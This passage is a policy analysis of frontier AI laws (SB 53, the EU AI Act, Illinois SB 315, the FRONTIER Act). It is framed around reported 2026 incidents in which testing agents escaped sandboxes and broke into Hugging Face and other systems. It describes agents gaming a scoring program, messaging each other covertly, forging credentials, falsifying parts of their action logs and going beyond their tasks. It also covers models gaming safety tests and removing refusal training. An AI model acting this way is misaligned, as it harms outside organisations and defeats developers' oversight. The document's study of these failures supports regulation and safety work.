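Seth and Sankarapu (2026) generalise this difficulty in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They argue that a model that hides an objective during behavioural tests produces the same results as a model without that objective, so good results can't show that a model has no hidden objective, however many tests the developer runs. They accept that such tests are enough to establish that a model has a capability, or to limit a specific fault such as bias.

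The argument strictly holds only for a model that conceals itself perfectly. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and suppose a model without one always passes the test. If a model with one would always pass too, a pass leaves the chance at 10%. If the test would catch half of such models, a pass lowers it to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.90), or about 5%. The value of a pass therefore depends on what share of models with hidden objectives the test would catch. Researchers can estimate this share by training hidden objectives into models and asking testers to find them, but nobody knows whether the estimate holds for a more capable model that acquired its objective by accident.

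Seth and Sankarapu also overstate what the laws require. SB 53 requires large developers to describe and report their risk assessments, and the EU's Code requires them to explain why the risk is acceptable. Neither requires proof that a model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 legal and policy texts in their survey at the source, and they say California dropped civil penalties after SB 1047, although SB 53 includes them. Their warning is more persuasive about readers, who may mistake a legally compliant report for proof of safety.

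As a remedy, Seth and Sankarapu propose examining models' internal workings. One method uses a "probe", a simple program that learns to recognise patterns in a model's internal activity. In one study they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But if only one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, the probe would raise about ten false alarms for each real case. Outside evaluators would also need access to a model's parameters or internal activity, which they rarely get. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that the methods are immature and that a probe can give consistent results without measuring the right thing, so they suggest voluntary trials before any legal requirement.

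The best reply to their argument is that tests can reveal danger even when they can't prove safety. Astra found and used two unknown flaws, which was enough to show that it could help an attacker, without any theory of its hidden objectives. The European Commission can order a developer to reduce risk on the basis of serious and substantiated concern, and one alarming result may be enough for that. The reply is stronger for capabilities than for behaviour, because a model can't fake an ability it lacks if the testers rule out cheating, but models sometimes behave worse in tests than in real use.

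The reply also becomes less useful as models improve. As long as a model fails a fair test of a dangerous ability, its developer can argue that it isn't capable enough to cause the harm. Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in OpenAI's framework, and OpenAI released it anyway. The company argued that its safeguards and monitoring would hold and that the model would mostly stay within its instructions. Such claims are much harder to test, and more developers will have to rely on them as their models reach the same level.

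### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model can't make most of those claims. Filters and account monitoring run on a company's servers, so they don't come with a downloaded copy. Refusal training does, because it changes the model's parameters, but the new owner can undo it with further training. Seth and Sankarapu point out that the tools auditors use to locate the source of a model's refusals could also help someone disable them. A regulator should therefore judge an open-weight model by what it can do with no safeguards.

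Tests of closed models give early warning, because open-weight models tend to acquire the same abilities later. If open-weight models were nine months behind, an official who learned in January that a closed model could plan a serious attack would have until about October to get software patched or screening in place. The delay varies by ability. In Li and colleagues' study of evaluation awareness, the four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, level with OpenAI's older models but well behind the newest from Anthropic and Google, at 0.89 and 0.87. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models, many of which are open-weight, had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. Other abilities may spread more slowly, but an official who plans around a long delay could have too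 little time to prepare.

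## The incidents of 2026 and the first enforcement

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, and within weeks Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own models. All the break-ins happened during training or testing, where it is least clear how both laws apply. California officials said that SB 53 didn't require a report, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies.

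### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already released, and a more capable research model that it didn't plan to release could hack. It had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from carrying out attacks, because these safeguards would have hidden what the models could do. It relied on a closed test environment to keep the models off the internet.

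In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI dates the escape to 8 July and the break-in to 11–13 July. The agents ran their own code on 41 of the worker systems behind Hugging Face's dataset service, obtained credentials for its live systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions in five days, according to *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a California State Assembly background paper for a hearing.

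OpenAI invited METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. About 1,200 agents were involved, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but they found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

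Nobody had told the agents to attack an outside company. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete because of an oversight, and they looked for another way to pass. OpenAI says they were trying to find the answers, but METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway.

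### Who knew what, and when

Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible, although OpenAI had seen signs of trouble since May.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training have found a way onto the internet. At about this time an OpenAI team notices some of the forbidden access and sees agents leaving each other messages. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents probing OpenAI's research network. On-call staff advise that the test can continue. |
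| 5–7 July | OpenAI discovers that agents have taken over an internal software service. It takes the service offline, makes repairs and resumes the hacking tests. |
| 8–13 July | Agents reach the internet again and break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was behind it. |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to the connection, and it informs Hugging Face. |
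| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports. |

On 27 June, OpenAI missed its best chance to prevent the attack. The responders had already worked out that agents in a hacking test were using an internal service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. According to OpenAI, the leaders of incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand its significance in early July, even though one of its teams had seen agents using one in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says more mildly that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

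This is awkward for any law based on disclosure, because the knowledge was scattered among teams that hadn't put it together.

OpenAI's safeguards were also in the wrong place. When OpenAI later ran its products' automatic review system on records of the incident, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions. In a similar test, OpenAI found that models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. These are OpenAI's own measurements, but if they are roughly right, ordinary ChatGPT users had much better protection than Hugging Face did.

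The outside investigation couldn't determine whether OpenAI had responded properly. Three researchers spent six days at the company, and their terms excluded the earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says that every removal important to the conclusions is marked in the text. METR also acknowledges that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions.

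### Other escapes

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own hacking tests. It found three cases in which Claude models had reached the internet through a badly configured test environment and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic had apparently not recognised the break-ins when they happened. It published the cases on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. Supporters of disclosure hope companies will learn from each other in this way, but OpenAI had made its announcement voluntarily.

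Another case took longer to emerge. Autonomous agents hijacked a German website in May, but the public learned of OpenAI's connection to the hijacking only when Reuters reported it in September, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

Nobody knows how complete this list is. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that other developers' silence doesn't mean their models have never escaped.

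### Why California didn't require a report

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told state legislators that the OpenAI case "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. In the hearing transcript published by CalMatters, he didn't go through the law's four kinds of critical safety incident one by one. Three of them clearly don't fit:

- **Theft of or tampering with a model.** The agents took code and credentials from Hugging Face. Neither report describes anyone stealing a frontier model's weights, and even that would count only if it led to death or injury.
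- **Catastrophe.** Nobody has reported harm on anything like the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage.
- **Loss of control.** OpenAI did lose control of its agents for several days, but the law counts this only if it causes death or bodily injury.

Whether the agents' conduct counts as deception of the developer is much harder to decide. The agents forged an administrator's credentials to get past OpenAI's access controls. METR also found that they had falsified parts of about 7% of the records it evaluated, so that the command shown differed from the one the agent had run. All the falsification it saw was on a small scale.

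KQED's claim that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running is too broad. The law excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it, but OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking. Falsifying its own records is not part of an agent's assignment to hack a target. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that hacking always involves tricking somebody's controls, so the test did elicit deception. That argument would be stronger for the forged credentials than for the falsified records.

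The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI could argue that its agents did limited damage and were only trying to pass a test. A regulator could answer that hundreds of agents had planned an attack together and tried to hide evidence from their developer, and that a more capable group might do the same to a hospital network or a power company. In its report, OpenAI calls the abilities involved "a critical shift in the security landscape".

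The state's conclusion is therefore defensible, but far from certain. Officials may not have considered the deception clause closely. The Assembly's background paper mentions only death, injury and damage above $1 billion, and nobody who questioned Snow about the threshold mentioned deception either. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That makes sense for an ordinary attack on an AI company, but here the company's own models carried out the attack.

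Other parts of SB 53 might still apply. If OpenAI promised monitoring or isolation in its safety framework and failed to provide it, the company broke the law regardless of how much damage the agents did. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI mentioned agents that kept trying to reach the internet in its confidential summaries on internal use.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. When she asked whether the state's portal had received any reports, Snow didn't give a number. He said that after the incidents his office had briefed developers on their duties, and that it was now, seven months after the law took effect, writing standard procedures for handling reports.

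### Would SB 1047 have done better?

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident because it had "multiple state pathways" to trigger it. The article doesn't specify which pathway he meant, but his claim can be tested against the bill's main requirements.

The requirement to be able to shut a model down would probably have made little difference, because OpenAI could already stop its agents. It stopped the hacking tests soon after investigating the July alert, and by 25 July it had halted all training and use of the research model. It could also have stopped its agents in June, but its staff decided not to.

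Yearly outside audits might have helped more. OpenAI had given many of its agents the same shared credentials for the internal service they later took over, and its alerts didn't reach the people who could have seen the pattern. A competent auditor might well have noticed both problems. The agents also used previously unknown software flaws. An audit would probably have missed those, but better isolation and faster escalation could have limited what the agents did with them.

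The duty of care is harder to assess. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage above $500 million. Hugging Face's losses were probably far smaller, but the state could still have sought penalties if a violation of that duty had caused lesser harm, including harm to property. It would have had to show that OpenAI had failed to take reasonable care to prevent a much larger disaster. The missed warnings would have been useful evidence, but a court might have found that they indicated only smaller dangers.

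Nathan Calvin of Encode makes a more cautious claim than Wiener, that California could have begun setting up mandatory audits and companies would have had to take more measures against loss of control. His claim is easier to support than Wiener's, which depends partly on how a court would have judged OpenAI's precautions. Wiener also had a political interest in the comparison, since he was running for Congress. In July he had told KQED that he still considered SB 53 a strong law. Newsom's office replied to Mission Local that the state had designed SB 53 to be updated as threats changed.

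### Does the AI Act cover a model in testing?

Under the AI Act, whether the law applied to the agents when they caused harm matters more than how much harm they caused. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the cases had raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers argue it does not, citing the Act's exclusion for models that companies use for research and development before placing them on the market.

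This argument is strongest for OpenAI's research model, which was responsible for most of the attack, because OpenAI had never offered it to anyone. If "placing on the market" means deliberately supplying a model, agents that break out of a test haven't been placed on the market, however much damage they do.

The argument for the exclusion is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, because an exclusion for unreleased models doesn't obviously cover new tests of a released one. OpenAI could argue that the version it tested, without safeguards, was different from the product. But the Act's duties for frontier developers apply to the model, and one of those duties is to test it.

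Another argument covers both models. The exclusion presumably exists so that researchers can experiment without full paperwork as long as nobody outside is affected. That reason no longer holds once an agent is operating inside another company's systems, so the Act should apply if the effects reach the EU. This is a sensible interpretation of the law's purpose, but a court that read "placing on the market" literally might reject it.

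Hugging Face is an American company, so OpenAI could also dispute the connection to Europe. The hijacking of the German website gives the AI Office a clearer case on that point, if investigators can establish which models were involved and how OpenAI was using them.

The Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, is clearer because it also covers models in development. By OpenAI's account, the Code's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach would have ended on 25 July. But the Code can't extend the Act, so if a court decided that the Act didn't apply to a model, the Commission couldn't fine the company just for breaking a promise in the Code.

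Timing also complicates enforcement. The EU's duties had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, nearly three weeks after the break-in ended. A company facing a fine might argue that the Commission can't punish a breach that ended before that date. This would be less of a problem if the Commission investigated the company's present safeguards.

So far the Commission has acted as though the Act applies. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in November that developers must always report such incidents and that they had done so, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. She didn't say when the reports arrived.

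### The Commission's first requests

Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, dates the first formal requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and says that companies with models in the upper tier received extra questions about their safety duties. The Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies, according to the news agency AWP, and the questions concerned copyright as well as safety.

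Virkkunen said in October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models ran in environments they couldn't break out of. So the first round of requests touched on the problem behind the incidents, even though it went to the whole industry.

Reports differ on when the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents themselves. Euronews reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating both companies. Constantin, relaying the story, wrote that the AI Office had sent them requests because the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. But on 9 November Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had sent specific questions about the incidents on Friday, 6 November.

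The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, helps reconcile these accounts. It states that the panel of independent experts had contributed questions to the incident requests since its special meeting on 9 October. The Commission most likely began a general round of requests on 24 August, which the October reports were probably describing, and sent a second round on 6 November that included the panel's questions. It may also have sent something in between that it hasn't announced.

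In the second round, the Commission asked the two companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessments and security. The Commission was right to request a complete list instead of an account of the well-known cases, but its questions also show how little the AI Office knew. Virkkunen said the office had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

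The EU has much stricter reporting rules than California, yet its regulator still depended partly on journalists to learn about incidents. A credible threat of fines might help if companies concealed the incidents, but if they failed to notice them, they need better monitoring, which faster reporting deadlines won't provide.

The word "investigating" in the October reports probably meant an informal inquiry, because on 9 November Virkkunen was still describing investigations as a possible next step after requests for information. The Commission's account of 25 November mentions no fine, order or formal proceeding against either company, and there appears to have been none by then. Officials need evidence before they can fine a company and must let it respond to that evidence, so the lack of formal action isn't necessarily a sign of weakness. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra between the two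 rounds of questions, so the models were changing faster than the inquiry was progressing.

### Action by American states

Several American states began to act sooner, mostly without laws about frontier models. On 3 August, Iowa's attorney general led 15 states in demanding information from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Later that month Alabama, one of the 15, issued a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Both offices accuse OpenAI of a "complete lack of oversight", which overstates the evidence. OpenAI had monitoring, and its staff investigated alerts but drew the wrong conclusions.

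California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened his own investigation by early September. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a report by POLITICO, explains that he may also have authority under a binding agreement OpenAI signed with him when it restructured in 2025. The agreement included security commitments and an internal committee to review each model's safety. Those commitments could be more useful than SB 53 if they are more specific than OpenAI's own framework.

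California has since sued OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures. Xinhua reported that the state is seeking penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, a general business law that predates frontier AI. When California went to court, the Commission was still asking questions, although it had much stronger powers under its AI law.

California was also still building its capacity to enforce such rules. In February, Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported that Bonta was setting up an AI accountability programme while his office investigated sexual images made by xAI's chatbot. He had sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter within weeks, but it is much easier for a lawyer to recognise an illegal image than to judge whether a developer's test environment was secure enough.

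### Staff and fines

The AI Office is also short of staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported in July that its evaluation unit had 36 people, barely one for each company that received a request in August. The unit can prioritize, since few of those companies develop the most capable models, but a single incident can produce more evidence than a team can read. METR's investigators had about 1,300 very long records of agents' actions and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. If the AI Office demanded the same records, it would need similar tools and might have to get them from a company it was investigating.

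The two laws also differ enormously in how much they can cost a company. With the AI Act's limit at 3% of turnover, a company with a turnover of $20 billion would earn the maximum penalties back in these times:

| Law | Maximum penalty | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | $600 million | About 11 days |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | About 26 minutes |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation | About 4 seconds |

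The last two figures could be higher, depending on how a court counts violations. If it counted each of the 17,600 hacking actions as a separate violation of the Unfair Competition Law, the total would be $44 million. No court is known to have accepted that way of counting, and OpenAI would contest it.

A company's managers will also consider how likely a penalty is. If they put the chance of the maximum penalty at one in twenty, the expected cost would be $30 million under the AI Act and $50,000 for a single violation of SB 53. It could be worth hiring a monitoring team to avoid the first, but the second is less than one engineer's salary.

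## What stronger rules would add

Higher fines would deter companies only from violations that somebody is likely to discover. Most proposals for stronger rules would change something other than fines, such as who checks a developer's claims, how early its duties begin or who can stop the developer.

### Compulsory audits

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to make large frontier developers hire independent auditors. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, otherwise follows SB 53 closely and has the same thresholds for computation and revenue. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains how the audits will work.

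From 1 January 2028, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. Every year, it must also hire an auditor with technical expertise in frontier model safety. This requirement starts on the same date or 90 days after the developer first counts as large, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act, assesses its internal controls and explains every deviation. The company then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report and send it to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. If it doesn't arrange an audit, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

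New York has nearly the same law without the audits. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and legislators later amended it. Accounts of the Act differ because some describe the older text. Levi and colleagues cite a minimum of $100 million in computing costs and a catastrophe threshold of 100 people, but CSIS reports that the final version has California's revenue test and a threshold of 50 people. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also describes the amended Act as sharing SB 53's template.

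| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Every year from 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |

CSIS lists 15 days for Illinois, but it finished its comparison before the governor signed the law. The 72-hour figure comes from Levi and colleagues' summary of the signed version.

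An auditor would have been useful in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which the Midas Project could read OpenAI's promises but not its autonomy tests. But a company whose framework promises very little can pass a compliance audit every year. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026, tries to deal with this. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), large developers would need a yearly compliance audit. The June draft had asked for one every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Under the bill, the largest developers would also have to give continuous access to a licensed verifier, which would judge whether their safeguards are good enough.

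"Good enough" means that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion of benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes, even if the likely victims get few of the benefits. Nobody can measure that probability with present tests, and a verifier who put it at 6% would have to fail the same model because the expected loss would be $60 billion.

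The usual complaint about audits is that the company picks and pays the auditor. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, said at a December 2026 panel that his state was trying to work out how to prevent this conflict of interest (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, objected that lawmakers first need to define what an audit would measure.

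The conflict of interest seems easier to fix, because a regulator could assign the auditors and charge the developers for them. Illinois already lets its emergency agency collect fees from large developers to cover the cost of running the Act, so this would be a fairly small step. Schruers's objection is harder to answer, because an agreed standard for what to measure would need better tests than anyone has now.

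### Duties during training and testing

OpenAI's request to California in August 2026 addresses the gap that its own agents exposed at Hugging Face. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wanted SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could breach an outside organisation's security and expose its confidential data.

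That describes the attack on Hugging Face almost exactly. It would not cover an agent that wiped a hospital's servers without reading anything on them, and it might not cover the hijacking of the German website. OpenAI separately asked for stronger protection against models that get around a developer's internal security. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who has often criticised the company, welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers.

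In September OpenAI also proposed that developers prepare a safety case before a frontier training run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and rail have used safety cases for decades.

A safety case for the hacking tests of summer 2026 might have claimed that the agents couldn't reach the internet, and that if they did, an alert would reach somebody who could stop the test. OpenAI would have needed evidence for both claims, such as a failed attempt by an outside team to break out. Agents found a way onto the internet in May, which would have disproved the first claim. OpenAI would then have had to stop the test, repair the environment and revise the case before resuming. Instead, on-call staff decided in June that the test could continue.

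A developer can't know before training what a model will be able to do, so a case written that early involves some guesswork. The developer can allow for this by assuming the model will be more capable than expected, and by pausing the run at set points to test the model and update the case. A harder problem to solve is that the developer writes the case itself, and may word it to fit its existing plans unless somebody outside the company can reject it.

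The FRONTIER Act would also apply at this stage. According to a summary of the bill from Trahan's office, developers would have to report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt, so the break-in at Hugging Face would probably have qualified. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is adding disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

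### Approval before release

Under the AI Act and SB 53, a developer can release its model unless somebody intervenes, and in California nobody has the power to intervene. An approval requirement would keep the model off the market until officials agreed to its release. The developer would give a public authority its test results and access to the model, and the authority would repeat the most important tests. If the authority were overworked, its backlog would delay a dangerous model, whereas under the current rules the model could be released before the authority had noticed the danger.

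OpenAI openly advocated licensing in 2023, according to CSIS. In 2026, after Anthropic had restricted Mythos, Kevin Hassett of the White House's National Economic Council said officials were considering a process in which companies would release such models only "after they've been proven safe". The order that followed in June instead lets companies voluntarily give the government access before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, now has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI to test models before release, but the federal government has no power to block a release.

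"Proven safe" is an impossible standard, however, because a model can pass one test and misbehave in the next, as Astra did. An authority that applied it literally would approve nothing. It would need a lower standard that developers can meet, for instance that a skilled outside team with full access has spent 500 hours trying to get the model to help with a pathogen and failed. Setting that standard would require a judgement about acceptable risk, but the authority would make it instead of the developer.

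The number of models to approve looks manageable. CSIS cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, of three models above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026 and about fifteen more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Updates are the bigger burden, since companies constantly change a model's filters and surrounding software while keeping its name. Requiring approval for every change would create a permanent backlog, but if updates were exempt, a company could get a cautious version approved and loosen it a week later. Approval at release would also have come too late to prevent the break-ins of 2026.

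An emergency power to stop a model is less ambitious but could apply at an earlier stage. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier who found such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, about 18% of the daily revenue of a company that takes in $20 billion a year, and wilful defiance would be a crime.

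This would give the United States a clearer power over unreleased models than the European Commission has. But the bill's threshold for a catastrophe is about as high as SB 53's. The Secretary probably couldn't have used the power against the agents that attacked Hugging Face without evidence that those agents were about to do something far worse.

### Liability for harm

SB 53 lets the state seek penalties but gives the victims of an accident no new right to compensation. They must rely on older law, which may require them to prove that the developer was careless. A liability statute could instead make the developer pay whenever its model contributed substantially to serious harm. A company that expects to pay has a reason to look for precautions that no regulator has thought of. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for AI liability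 rules in November 2026.

Liability works poorly when the harm is larger than the company. Suppose a developer has assets of $50 billion, and each year its model has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year.

But the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only

0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million a year.

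If a precaution costs $200 million a year and removes the danger, everyone else should want the company to take it, but the company comes out $150 million a year ahead by skipping it. A court can't change this by awarding higher damages, because the company couldn't pay them.

Compulsory insurance with $200 billion of cover would raise the money available to pay victims to $250 billion, and the expected cost to $250 million a year. The precaution would then be worth its price, provided that the insurer lowered the premium for a company that took it. But private insurers may offer far less cover than that, and they have few past claims from which to set a price. Incident reports could help them set one.

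Courts could also award extra damages for small accidents that might easily have been disasters. In the example, $950 million of expected harm a year has no effect on the company's decisions. If smaller accidents of the same kind had a 10% chance of happening each year, extra damages of $9.5 billion per accident would add that $950 million to its expected yearly costs, and the company could pay the damages. But a judge would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that didn't happen, which even expert testers can't do reliably.

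Victims may also struggle to prove which model an attacker used, or that the attacker needed it. Liability is no use against human extinction, the most extreme fear, because no one would be alive to bring a claim.

### Agreed limits on pace

All of these rules apply to one company at a time, and any company can say it would do more if its competitors did too. In July 2026, 1,134 people in the AI industry asked the federal government for a way to slow the race, according to The Next Web. One of them, a Google DeepMind employee, later said that government was still needed despite OpenAI's two-week pause in some of its training, because only the leaders are in a position to slow down. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wants a national law with a mechanism for pausing. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for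 coordination among companies and between countries.

An agreement would have to limit something outsiders can count. Suppose the leading developers agreed not to start any training run above a certain size for six months. Inspectors would need to see chip records and electricity use at large data centres, and each company would need to find out quickly if another had cheated. The companies might also need the government's permission, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Even then, developers could keep improving models through post-training, so the limit would slow only part of their progress.

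Lehane himself makes a good argument against slowing down. He expects persistent attacks by AI systems and says defenders will need much better models than the open ones, many of them Chinese, that are only months behind. A three-month pause would cut a nine-month lead to six months if the developers of open models kept up their pace.

This trade could leave defenders safer, even with a shorter lead, if developers use the three months to repair leaky test environments and patch important software. If everyone just waits and then carries on, the three months are lost. An agreement should therefore set conditions for resuming training, which would make it much like a safety case that all the companies have to meet.

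### The case against stronger rules

Opponents' most common argument is about cost. Schruers says that inconsistent state rules burden small businesses most and could drive some of them out of states with strict rules. His trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions.

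That estimate covers all state AI laws, while frontier laws put nearly all their burden on companies that can easily afford it. The FRONTIER Act's main duties would apply to developers with revenue above $50 million that, with their affiliates, have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. This would cover the well-funded start-ups that SB 53 largely misses, while still exempting small companies. Cost is a more serious objection to requiring approval before release, because a newcomer with one product may not survive a six-month wait that would barely affect a large company.

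Established companies could also shape the rules to suit themselves. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider suggested that OpenAI gets to advertise its unreleased models as frighteningly good at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that companies condemn an irresponsible race while fighting sensible rules. He noted that less than a year earlier, some of those now asking for regulation had been pushing to overturn most state AI laws. Both may be right, since a company can sincerely want regulation and still prefer rules that cost its competitors more.

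Regulators' lack of expertise is a stronger argument, because every proposal needs somebody who can tell a good safety argument from a bad one. Alan Butler, of the privacy group EPIC, favours more oversight but questions whether existing federal agencies know enough to provide it. Four governors who want a say in AI rules also conceded that government doesn't understand the technology well enough, according to a post quoted in Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026). Licensed private verifiers could help, but they would recruit from the same small group of people as developers. Regulators can learn a great deal by reading incident reports and repeating tests, so it may make sense to give them modest powers early and larger ones later.

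President Trump argues that onerous rules would give the advantage to foreign adversaries. This is a reasonable worry about a long pause by American companies alone, but not about audits, which take some staff time and needn't delay a model.

State frontier laws also conflict less than the word "patchwork" suggests. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours meets the usual deadline in California, New York and Illinois. Schruers's best example of a real conflict comes from online safety, where laws require age checks while restricting the data needed to perform them. Contradictions could still appear as more states write their own definitions.

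### Washington and the states in December 2026

No federal statute overrides the state frontier AI laws, although opponents have tried several times to get one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. EPIC argues that a president can't cancel state laws by order (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

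Pressure can work without legal force, though. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate, calling Fiefia's frontier bill "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The administration has since turned to a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported the next day. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers:

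1. The company monitors its models during training and use, and makes sure they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring and controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and sees that the company fixes the problems.

On paper, the accord goes further than SB 53, which doesn't require monitoring during training or an audit. But the accord specifies no common auditor or test method, leaves the companies to agree on standards among themselves, and creates no legal duty. A company could make its promises binding in California by copying them into its SB 53 framework.

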